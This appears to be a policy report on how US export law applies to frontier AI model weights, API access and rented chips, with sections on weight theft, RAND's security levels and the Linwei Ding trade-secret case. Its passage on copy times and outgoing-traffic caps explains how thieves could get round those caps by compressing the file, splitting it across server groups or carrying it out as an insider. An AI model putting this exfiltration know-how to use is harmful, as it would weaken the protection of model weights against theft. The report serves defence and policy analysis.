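# What export law cannot reach: theft, API access and remote use of frontier AI models

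## What counts as an export, and who needs a license?

Export controls require people and companies to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the controls on items with both civilian and military uses are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act gives the president power over the export, reexport and in-country transfer of commodities, software and technology. Presidents exercise this power through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Commerce also investigates civil and criminal violations, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office.

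BIS applied these rules to artificial intelligence in October 2022. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) recounts that it restricted exports of the chips that train advanced AI models, and of the machines that make such chips, to hold back certain foreign military and intelligence services. Chips suit this kind of law fairly well because they are physical objects sold by known companies, and customs officers can in principle inspect them.

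Export law is poorly suited to frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day. A thief can copy one without anyone's permission. A user in an excluded country can query one over the internet without holding a copy. A company barred from buying the best American chips can rent time on them in a third country and train a rival model there. Whether the law covers any of these cases depends on what counts as an export and who needs a license.

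### From item to license

An exporter first determines whether BIS has jurisdiction over the item. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, covers any item in the United States and any item of American origin anywhere in the world. It also covers foreign-made items if controlled American content makes up enough of their value. The threshold is usually 25 percent, or 10 percent for a few embargoed countries, and some items have no minimum. Separate "foreign direct product" rules extend jurisdiction to certain items that foreigners make with American technology or equipment.

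Published information and software fall outside the EAR, which matters for AI because some developers post their models for anyone to download.

Not every item within BIS's jurisdiction needs a license, so the exporter next checks the item against the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number. Advanced AI chips, for instance, are in entry 3A090, and computers that contain them are in 4A090. An exporter who is unsure of the right number can ask BIS. An item within BIS's jurisdiction that no entry describes is labeled EAR99. Exporting it usually doesn't require a license, unless it is going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted buyer, or is intended for a forbidden use.

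Whether a supplier needs a license also depends on the destination, the buyer and the intended use. For example, a supplier needs a license to ship H100s, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, to China. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which also includes Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Germany as a destination doesn't trigger the requirement, but the supplier still needs a license if the buyer is a German subsidiary of a Chinese parent company. Since November 2026, a supplier has also needed a license if it knows that a German data center will use the chips to provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power.

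BIS also names particular foreign organizations on its Entity List. Exports to them need a license, which BIS usually refuses. Part 744 of the EAR contains the end-use rules, or rules on how items are used. Lawyers often call these catch-all controls because they can cover items that the Commerce Control List does not. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS warned in 2025 guidance that giving others access to advanced chips for training AI models could trigger these controls if the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in a D:5 country.

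BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The letter specifies which transfers now need a license, for example because they carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to a foreign military-intelligence service. BIS does not have to publish the letter, and it did not publish the one that restricted two models from the AI developer Anthropic in June 2026, as National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes.

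If an export requires a license, the exporter first looks for a license exception, a standing permission for some class of transactions. If none fits, it applies for a license. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, then grants the license, grants it with conditions or refuses it. For many items, BIS publishes its review policy in advance. Under a policy of "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal unless it can show why its case is different.

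The licensing system depends on exporters to apply for licenses themselves, since the government does not inspect every file sent abroad. It relies on companies that have staff and assets within reach of American courts and would rather comply than risk prosecution.

### What the law treats as an export

Under the central definition, an export is an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so emailing a file to Singapore counts as much as flying a crate there. A reexport is the same act between two foreign countries. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, even if the item doesn't move. A bank in Kuala Lumpur would make an in-country transfer if it sold its server to a military laboratory in the city, or if it kept the server and put it to a different use.

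Technology and source code (the form of a program that programmers write and read) can also be exported without crossing a border. BIS calls it a release when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or code, or receives either in conversation or in writing. A release inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to the country where the person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. U.S. permanent residents, refugees and others whom immigration law protects do not count as foreign persons, according to the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*, a compliance page for researchers. The definition of a deemed export also excludes object code, the compiled form that a machine runs and people can hardly read.

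Two other provisions matter to AI companies. First, a person who hands over passwords, decryption keys or similar "access information", knowing that this will result in an unauthorized release of software or technology, needs the same authorization as for handing over the software or technology itself. Second, sending or storing unclassified software or technology abroad is not an export if it stays encrypted from end to end to a stated standard, no third party gets the means of decryption, and nobody intentionally stores it in a D:5 country. A developer could therefore keep an encrypted backup of a model on a server in Ireland without exporting it, provided that the company running the server has no key.

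### Weights, API access and rented chips

To build an AI model, a developer first designs its architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output, and writes it in computer code. Before training, the model's output is close to meaningless. Training feeds the model large quantities of data and adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside it, called model weights, to improve the output. BIS singled out the weights for control because the architecture and supporting code are often public, or easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train.

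A foreigner who obtains a model's weights and has enough chips to run them can train the model further and remove its safeguards. They can also use it without the developer's knowledge, and the developer cannot switch the copy off.

API access gives him much less. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send text to a model and receive its output over the internet. The weights stay on the provider's machines, and the provider can log the traffic, refuse a request or close the account. The customer keeps only the output, but a large collection of outputs can still be valuable because he can use it to train a model of his own. This technique is called distillation, and it is unauthorized when the provider's terms forbid it.

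Customers who rent chips for raw computing power connect to a data center, load their own code and data, train a model and download its weights, all without touching the chips. The industry calls this infrastructure as a service (IaaS). In platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also manages the tools for building software, and in software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses a finished program online. API access to a finished model is closest to SaaS. Analysts often count rented capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

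Using a model through an API and renting chips are both forms of remote access, meaning the use of an item over a network from another location. Because the item itself does not move, a statute about exports, reexports and transfers does not obviously cover remote access. The law firm Freshfields wrote in its July 2026 guide, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility*, that the EAR did not generally control remote access unless it involved the export of a controlled item. Congress has been considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act (RASA), that would give BIS express power over it.

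### The control on weights, from 2025 to 2026

The Commerce Control List briefly had an entry for model weights, numbered 4E091. BIS created it in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which also set a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips. The entry covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, BIS did not believe that any existing model met this threshold yet, but expected the leading ones to reach it soon.

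BIS excluded published weights from the controls, as the EAR generally does. It also excluded closed weights (those a developer keeps to itself) if the model had taken less computation to train than the most powerful published model, so the threshold would rise whenever someone released a larger open model. Closed models built on published weights were excluded too, as long as the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent of the total, whichever was higher.

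A developer needed a license to send weights above the line anywhere in the world, with a presumption of denial outside a short list of allies. BIS reasoned that any copy abroad raised the risk of theft or diversion, even in an allied country with good controls of its own. It wanted the best American weights stored overseas only under strict security conditions.

The rule also covered foreign models. If a company trained a large enough model on chips subject to the EAR, the weights became subject to the EAR too, even if the data center was abroad and no American had taken part. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) points out that a Chinese company would have needed a US license to transfer its own model to another Chinese company inside China. Few companies would probably have applied for one, but the provision shows that BIS had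 recognized the problem of rented chips and tried to address it by controlling the models trained on them.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would rescind and replace it, so these requirements never took effect in practice. The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another year and a half. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, GAO found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect even though Commerce was acting as if it were not.

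BIS has replaced the Diffusion Rule's controls on chips, but not its controls on model weights. It released an interim final rule on November 15, 2026, which took effect on November 19 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule binds companies while BIS collects comments. It formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, and according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it deletes both entry 4E091 and the jurisdiction over foreign-trained weights. It adds tighter license requirements for chips and the new end-use rule for data centers that serve Chinese companies. As of December 2026, then, no entry on the Commerce Control List is specific to AI model weights.

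That leaves unpublished weights under the general provisions, where their status is unclear. BIS has described AI models as software programs, yet it put their weights in a class reserved for technology (the "E" in 4E091). The EAR define technology roughly as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and information that does not meet the definition is outside the EAR. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the June 2026 letter to Anthropic never identified that other item. If weights do qualify as technology or software, their natural classification today is EAR99. They would then need a license only for an embargoed destination, a listed user or a forbidden use, or when an is-informed letter required one.

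### One model, five cases

Suppose an American company has trained a frontier model and has not published the weights. The table covers four events involving that model, and then the case of a foreign company that builds a competing model on American chips in a third country.

| Case | Who acts | What crosses the border | Would anyone apply for a license? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The developer copies the model to a data center abroad | The developer | The weights | Yes, the developer, if the destination, user, use or a letter from BIS triggers a requirement |
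| (b) The developer opens the weights to a foreign employee in California | The developer | Nothing physically; the law may deem it an export to the employee's country | Yes, the developer, if the weights count as controlled technology |
| (c) A customer queries the model from abroad | The customer and the provider | Questions in one direction, outputs in the other | Disputed |
| (d) A thief copies the model and takes it abroad | The thief | The weights | No |
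| (e) A foreign company trains a rival on rented chips | The renter and the data center | The chips, earlier; then the renter's data and the new model's weights | Disputed; if anyone, the chip supplier or the data center operator |

Copying the weights to a foreign data center is the case the system handles best, because there is a known exporter, a file and a destination. If BIS wants to stop the transfer, it can require a license and refuse to grant it. The obstacle in late 2026 is policy, since BIS has removed the entry that would have made the license requirement routine.

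The case of the employee in California is harder than it looks. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, and a file of weights is not source code in any ordinary sense. Showing her the file is therefore an export to her home country if it counts as technology, but not if it is closer to object code. The Diffusion Rule classified weights as technology, which settled the question, and exempted certain permanent employees. Now that the rule is gone, the question is open again, at least for companies that have not received a letter about their foreign staff.

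A thief who takes an item out of the country exports it, because the definition of an export includes "taking" an item out in any manner. But the thief is also the person who would have to apply for a license.

A customer abroad who uses a model through an API receives only text. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS told cloud companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Its June 2026 letter, however, treated API access to a model as a release, a position Mayer Brown calls novel.

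For the model trained on rented chips, any license would be for the hardware. The November 2026 rule requires one when a supplier knows that its chips are going to a foreign data center that gives D:5 companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. TechCrunch equated this to the maximum output of about 750 H100s, The Vanguard USA reported. An operator that already has the chips and later starts serving such customers also needs authorization, because BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. The renter needs no license for the chips if it stays below the threshold, and the rule no longer covers its model's weights.

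According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS also maintains that an October 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals, a claim that surprised many in the industry. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the statutory authority for every part of the new rule while RASA remains a bill. If the rented chips are in Virginia, they have not been exported.

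## How could model weights be stolen, and which laws apply to the thief?

To steal a model's weights, a thief only has to copy a file. The developer keeps its own copy and may not notice the theft. The file is hard to secure because the chips that run the model need the weights in usable form. A developer with millions of customers also has to protect copies in several data centers.

Outsiders can break into the developer's network through a software flaw or with an employee's stolen password, then work their way to the servers that hold the weights. An insider may already have permission to access them. Every developer also depends on hardware and software from other companies, and an attacker can tamper with a component before the developer installs it. Many developers run their models in cloud companies' data centers or give the weights to a business partner, so they depend on those companies'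 staff and security as well as their own.

### RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied these routes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research institute RAND. They used published incidents and interviews with specialists to list 38 distinct methods of attack and estimate how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. They then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each a set of measures that should stop most attempts by one class and any weaker classes.

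| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; some already have access to the company |
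| SL4 | Leading state hacking services on a standard operation | About 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The best state services on a top-priority operation | About 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The lower levels mostly require ordinary corporate security, such as prompt software updates and two-factor logins. To reach SL3, a developer has to keep the weights on a few systems, give few people access to them and treat its own employees as a possible threat. SL4 and SL5 require measures more common in military programs, including isolated networks and heavy physical security. Nevo and colleagues thought a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

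The budgets in the table are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. A state service that could steal such a model's weights in a standard operation would spend at most a tenth of that.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which level a developer has reached. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures should protect its weights from most attackers, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company. By its own account, it was short of SL4 and arguably of SL3, which covers insiders. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has since extended the method to the research ideas behind a model, and lists 44 ways to attack them. These ideas are harder to protect than weights because they are scattered across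 code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. RAND also says that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower levels, but this is an informed guess and does not show how well they would withstand an attack by a state.

Outside inspection would give a better answer. In another report, RAND studied how regulators enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, and which of their methods could apply to AI. It concluded that enforcing such standards requires a capable institution, written security requirements, a way to verify compliance and penalties for companies that fall short.

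### How long the copying takes

The size of the weights file helps defenders because a large file takes longer to copy. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second.

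Limits on outgoing traffic are therefore a defense, because answers to customers are mostly text, which is tiny compared with the weights. Suppose the servers holding one copy of the model send out 10,000 tokens per second. A token is a fragment of text averaging about four bytes, so that comes to about 40 kilobytes per second. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at that rate, a thief would need about 290 days to get the terabyte out, even using the whole connection. Customers would be getting no answers and would complain long before then. Anthropic included an early version of such limits in its May 2025 measures.

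A thief could get around the cap in several ways. Developers have to move weights in bulk from the machines that train a model to the data centers that serve it, and an intruder may find that path. The thief could halve the size of the file, with some loss of quality, by rounding each number to half a byte. Someone who controlled 100 such groups of servers could take a different part of the file from each and finish in three days. An insider with access to the machines could carry the whole terabyte out on a pocket-sized drive.

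The cap also does little to protect documents. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, copied an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Even at a generous 100 kilobytes a page, those files would total 1.4 gigabytes and take about three hours to send at 1 megabit per second.

### What is known about past thefts

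Weights have leaked before. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 the weights of an older model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer that had early access. Nobody had to break in to get either set of weights, because the developer had already given the file to someone else.

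At least one frontier developer has also been hacked. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

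None of these was a theft of frontier weights by a state. The claim that states have stolen such weights, or could, is inferred from what their hackers have done elsewhere. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai hacker whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security and to a break-in at the Treasury. It also sanctioned a Sichuan company for its part in Salt Typhoon, a group that had entered the networks of several major American telecommunications companies, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Treasury Sanctions Company, Hacker Associated with Salt Typhoon*. Hackers who can do that can plausibly get into an AI company, but these cases don't show whether they have.

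A lack of public reports doesn't show whether model weights have been stolen. Copying leaves the original file in place, so the developer may never learn of the theft, or may learn of it and keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year about a lesser intrusion. A government that discovers the theft through its own spying has good reason to keep the discovery secret. If the thief is a state, it can run the model in private. If it offered the model to the public under another name, outsiders might struggle to tell whether the model was stolen or trained on the original's outputs.

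The absence of public reports of a theft is better evidence against a leak or a criminal theft than against theft by a state. The people who leaked LLaMA wanted everyone to have it, so the leak was public knowledge within days. A criminal gang would probably try to sell the weights or hold them for ransom. A state that stole weights for military or intelligence use would have no such reason to reveal the theft.

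### Why a license requirement does not stop a thief

A thief who sends stolen weights abroad without a required license commits an offense under ECRA that carries up to 20 years in prison. But the thief would never apply for the license, so BIS has no chance to refuse it.

There is some doubt over whether he would need a license at all, since unpublished weights are now probably EAR99. He could usually send them to an ordinary company in China without one, but not to an organization on the Entity List or a military-intelligence user. An is-informed letter adds little because it binds the company that receives it, and the thief has received nothing. BIS could remove most of the doubt by restoring its deleted entry for model weights. That would give prosecutors an additional charge against someone who has already committed a crime by stealing the file. The harder problems are keeping him from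 the file and arresting him afterward. (Whether a control on weights is worth having for other reasons is the subject of the next section.)

An export label does little on its own, as a recent case outside AI shows. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, copied more than 3,600 files from his employer in 2023, including blueprints for sensors that detect nuclear missile launches. Many of the files were marked "EXPORT CONTROLLED". Gong pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets, and a court sentenced him to 46 months in prison, according to CBS News' *California man sentenced to federal prison for stealing missile tracking secrets*.

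### What the theft statutes require

The charge against Gong comes from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which defines two crimes. To prove theft of trade secrets (section 1832 of the federal criminal code), prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly took a trade secret, meant to use it for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The maximum sentence is 10 years per count. To prove economic espionage (section 1831), they must show that the defendant took the secret intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

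Both crimes depend on the stolen material being a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others don't know it. The unpublished weights of a frontier model easily fit this definition, unless the developer was careless with them. It is easier to dispute whether documents fit. Ding's lawyers argued at his trial that the files he copied were not trade secrets, and that prosecutors were turning Google's employee rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

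Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the developer can sue the thief in federal court. It has to show that it owned a trade secret and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it by improper means, such as theft, bribery or a breach of a duty of secrecy. The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal case, where prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A court can award damages and order the defendant to stop using the secret, and in extraordinary cases it can have the stolen material seized before the defendant knows of the suit. Speed matters because an order against further copying does little once the weights are on a server in another country. The act does not count reverse engineering as improper, which matters more for distillation than for theft.

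Prosecutors would naturally charge an intruder under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. For the act's most general offense, they must show that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or went beyond the access he had, and obtained information. The information need not be a trade secret. The act is much weaker against insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is allowed to open a file does not violate the act by opening it for a bad reason. The act probably would not cover an engineer who works on the weights every day and takes a copy home.

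### The case of Linwei Ding

Ding's case tested the first of these statutes on AI secrets. Google hired him in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centers, and his job gave him permission to open confidential files about them. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), from May 2022 he pasted the contents of files into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google logged its employees' file transfers and used software to detect data leaving its network, but still took 19 months to find the uploads.

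The files described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built around graphics chips, a special network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The secrets did not include model weights. A company with these files could try to build the kind of data center used to train a frontier model, but it would still have to train the model.

Less than a month after the uploads began, a Beijing startup called Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He spent that winter in China and met investors on its behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to make software for AI data centers. In a document he sent to its chat group, the company claimed experience with Google's platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

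On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more files while he was in China, and Google noticed for the first time. He told an investigator that he had only wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he did not mention the thousand or more files he had taken earlier. On three days that month, a colleague scanned his badge at the office door so that he would seem to be at work. Ding then booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, 2024, and resigned. On December 29, Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on January 6, the day before his flight.

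Export controls had little bearing on Ding's case. He became a permanent resident of the United States in 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, so from then on he was not a foreign person under the deemed-export rule. Google therefore needed no license to show him even sensitive files during the period of the theft. Prosecutors did not charge him with an export violation.

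They charged him with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, which put the stolen trade-secret material at more than 2,000 pages. (The larger figure of 14,000 pages is the government's estimate for all 1,255 documents that he transferred.)

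On August 20, 2026, less than seven months after the jury convicted Ding, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of espionage and upheld the other seven convictions. Chhabria had ruled before the trial that prosecutors did not need to show that China had sponsored the theft, Courthouse News reported. They did need to show that when Ding stole the files, he meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Their evidence of his plans to work with Chinese state bodies dated from the autumn of 2023, but the uploads had ended that spring. Prosecutors pointed out that he had downloaded the same files to his own laptop in December 2023, but Chhabria answered that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. The evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, in words quoted in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026).

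On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Prosecutors had asked for almost six years in prison, and his lawyers for home confinement. The sentence was above the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what Ding had done, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal on the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

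On October 19 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four firms linked to MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup program, under a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. According to the indictment, Ding had transferred seven percent of Zhisuan to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for capital. MiraclePlus denies that it invested and says it had no warning of the sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

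### When the thief is a state abroad

Ding lived in California and worked for the company he stole from. Prosecutors had his laptop, his accounts and his travel records, but the espionage charge still failed. A foreign intelligence officer who takes weights over the internet leaves less evidence of his identity, but once the government has identified him, it should have little trouble proving whom he meant to benefit.

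The greater difficulty is getting the thief into court. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so an indictment of a Chinese officer has no practical effect unless he travels to a country that will hand him over. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against Yin for hacking between 2013 and 2015. The State Department offered up to $2 million each for information leading to the arrest or conviction of Yin and his associate Zhou Shuai, according to dpa-AFX's *US Imposes Sanctions On Chinese Hackers Who Sold Data From Sensitive Networks* (2025).

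The statutes also differ in their reach abroad. The Economic Espionage Act covers acts overseas if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if an act furthering the crime took place in the United States. Copying weights from a server in Virginia should meet that test. If a foreign hacker takes the same weights from a data center in Malaysia, prosecutors would have to find some other step in the theft that took place in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is broader, since it protects computers abroad whose use affects American commerce.

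Foreign states are generally immune from civil suits in American courts, and exceptions such as the one for commercial activity fit espionage badly. A developer could sue a foreign company that used the stolen weights, but it would struggle to collect damages unless the company had assets in the United States or in a country that would enforce the judgment.

Cases against companies can also fail after years of work. In July 2026, a few days into the trial, the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case that accused a group of Chinese steel companies of stealing DuPont's method for making titanium dioxide (Berg, 2026, *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*). Sanctions are quicker because the government can impose them without a trial, as it did on Zhisuan. They can hurt a firm that has American assets or uses American banks, but they do not recover the stolen file.

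### More time to bring export cases

On August 7, 2026, senators Jon Husted, a Republican from Ohio, and Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced a bill to extend the time limit for bringing export control cases under ECRA from five years to ten. The US Senate's *To provide for a ten-year statute of limitations for export control violations* (2026) would let the government start a civil case by issuing a charging letter within ten years of the violation. Prosecutors would have ten years from the latest date of the violation to obtain an indictment. The sponsors say Chinese smuggling operations often take longer than five years to uncover and prosecute, according to The Siasat Daily.

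For stolen weights, the extra time would help only if the theft came to light years later and the transfer abroad also broke export law. It would not have changed the Ding case, in which prosecutors obtained their first indictment less than two years after the uploads began. The trade-secret and hacking charges that prosecutors are more likely to bring would keep the general federal limit of five years. The bill is better suited to chip smuggling, where investigators may have to work through several layers of shell companies to find the real buyer.

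The Senate bill went to the Banking Committee. A House version, from Republican Ryan Mackenzie and Democrat Joaquin Castro, has advanced further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 44 votes to none on April 22, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). If neither becomes law before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, both will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

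## Do export controls on weights add security if theft is the main way they leak?

A stolen copy of a frontier model would give a rival state or a terrorist group nearly everything the developer has. BIS wrote its 2025 control on model weights with this danger in mind, but never enforced it and has since deleted it. Thieves would ignore a license requirement, so restoring the control would reduce theft only if it changed how the companies that hold the weights behave.

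### Why a license rule might add nothing

Frontier developers make money by selling access to their models. A customer who held the weights could run the model without paying, so developers give them to few outsiders and have even less reason to sell them to a Chinese competitor. A license requirement would therefore forbid a sale that no developer was planning. A hacker could still copy the weights from a data center in Virginia, and export law does not regulate how well the developer guards them there.

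BIS accepted much of this when it wrote the control. It listed three groups that can exploit a closed model's weights: the developer, companies that negotiate directly with the developer or with a firm that runs the model, and criminals or spies who have stolen the weights. It also judged that developers keep their most advanced weights to themselves.

The best-documented intrusions also support the objection. The hacker who got into OpenAI's messaging system in 2023 and Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, both took secrets from American companies' own systems. Neither took weights, but someone who wanted weights could try the same routes, and a ban on storing weights abroad would not block either route.

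The objection is weaker where it assumes that developers keep their weights at home. BIS expected American developers to need copies abroad to serve foreign customers well. Developers also give weights to outsiders, as Meta and Mistral did before their models leaked. If those transfers had required a license, a licensing officer could have asked how the recipient would protect the file. But both models were far too small for the 2025 control, and Mistral is French, so these cases show only that a voluntary transfer can lead to a leak.

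### Fewer copies abroad

BIS argued mainly that every copy abroad gives thieves another place to steal the weights. It also thought weights were easier to divert than chips, which Chinese companies had already bought through foreign subsidiaries. A smuggler has to move every chip he wants to use, but he needs to get a model's weights only once, because he can then copy them on ordinary computers and send them anywhere. BIS warned that a terrorist organization that got the weights could permanently use all of the model's capabilities.

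Even without a rule, a developer has some reason to limit the number of copies, and RAND's SL3 requires such a limit. The developer may lose sales and some of its technical lead in a theft, but other people suffer if the thief uses the model for cyberattacks or weapons research. A company that weighs only its own losses will probably open more foreign sites than the public would want. This is the usual argument for regulating a dangerous activity, and it applies even if every developer is careful and honest.

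### Security conditions on foreign data centers

A license can also come with conditions, and BIS relied heavily on these. It let companies based in the United States or any of 18 partners, such as Japan and Germany, store controlled weights in most of the world without applying for a license if the data center met certain security standards. They could not do this in arms-embargoed countries or Macau.

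The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* required the operator to keep the weights on machines that no other organization used. (A VEU, or "validated end user", is a company that the Bureau has approved in advance.) The operator also had to examine every interface through which someone could reach the weights, work out how much data it needed to send for its proper purpose, and cap the traffic at that rate. If the cap was still high enough to let all the weights out within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow API that it had checked for ways to extract the model.

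For a one-terabyte model, the six-month threshold is about half a megabit per second. A single group of servers that sends out 40 kilobytes of text per second stays below it. A service that combines the traffic of many such groups would exceed the threshold and have to meet the stricter requirement.

The physical standards required server rooms without windows, and either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes. An accredited outside assessor had to certify each year that the data center met federal security standards written for the government's most sensitive unclassified systems. BIS could also audit the site and its records.

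These measures deal with theft much more directly than a license requirement alone. However, a developer could have met them in Brazil and still guarded the same weights less carefully at its main site in the United States. BIS might have been able to close this gap by making permission to host abroad depend on a company's security everywhere. It had already attached a company-wide condition to chip exports, requiring American companies to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States to qualify for one of its authorizations. BIS has not tested whether it could legally use the same leverage to regulate security inside American data centers.

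The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since dropped the conditions. According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule removes the license exception for weights and the data center authorization along with the control itself. The text of that rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), presents the rescission as a formality that completes what BIS announced in May 2025.

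The same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion to forbidden buyers more likely than in most countries. It exempts US-based companies that meet certain reporting requirements. An American developer can therefore install its own chips in Malaysia and load its best weights onto them without meeting the 2025 security standards, unless BIS sends it a letter or one of the general prohibitions applies. BIS has made the chips in that data center harder to divert, but it has dropped its rules for protecting the weights loaded on them.

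### Screening staff

Another reply is that deemed-export rules lead to some screening of staff. If a company needs a license before it shows weights to a foreign employee, the government can vet that employee first.

The control that BIS wrote would have done very little to screen the people most able to steal weights, because it exempted deemed exports to people employed by companies based in the United States or a partner country. That exemption covers every American frontier developer. BIS had practical reasons for it, since these companies employ many foreign researchers and would have struggled to work if each one needed a license.

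Another weakness of deemed-export rules is that they screen people by citizenship and immigration status, which are poor predictors of theft. The rules did not cover Ding, a permanent resident, and they would not cover an American engineer with a motive to steal, such as gambling debts.

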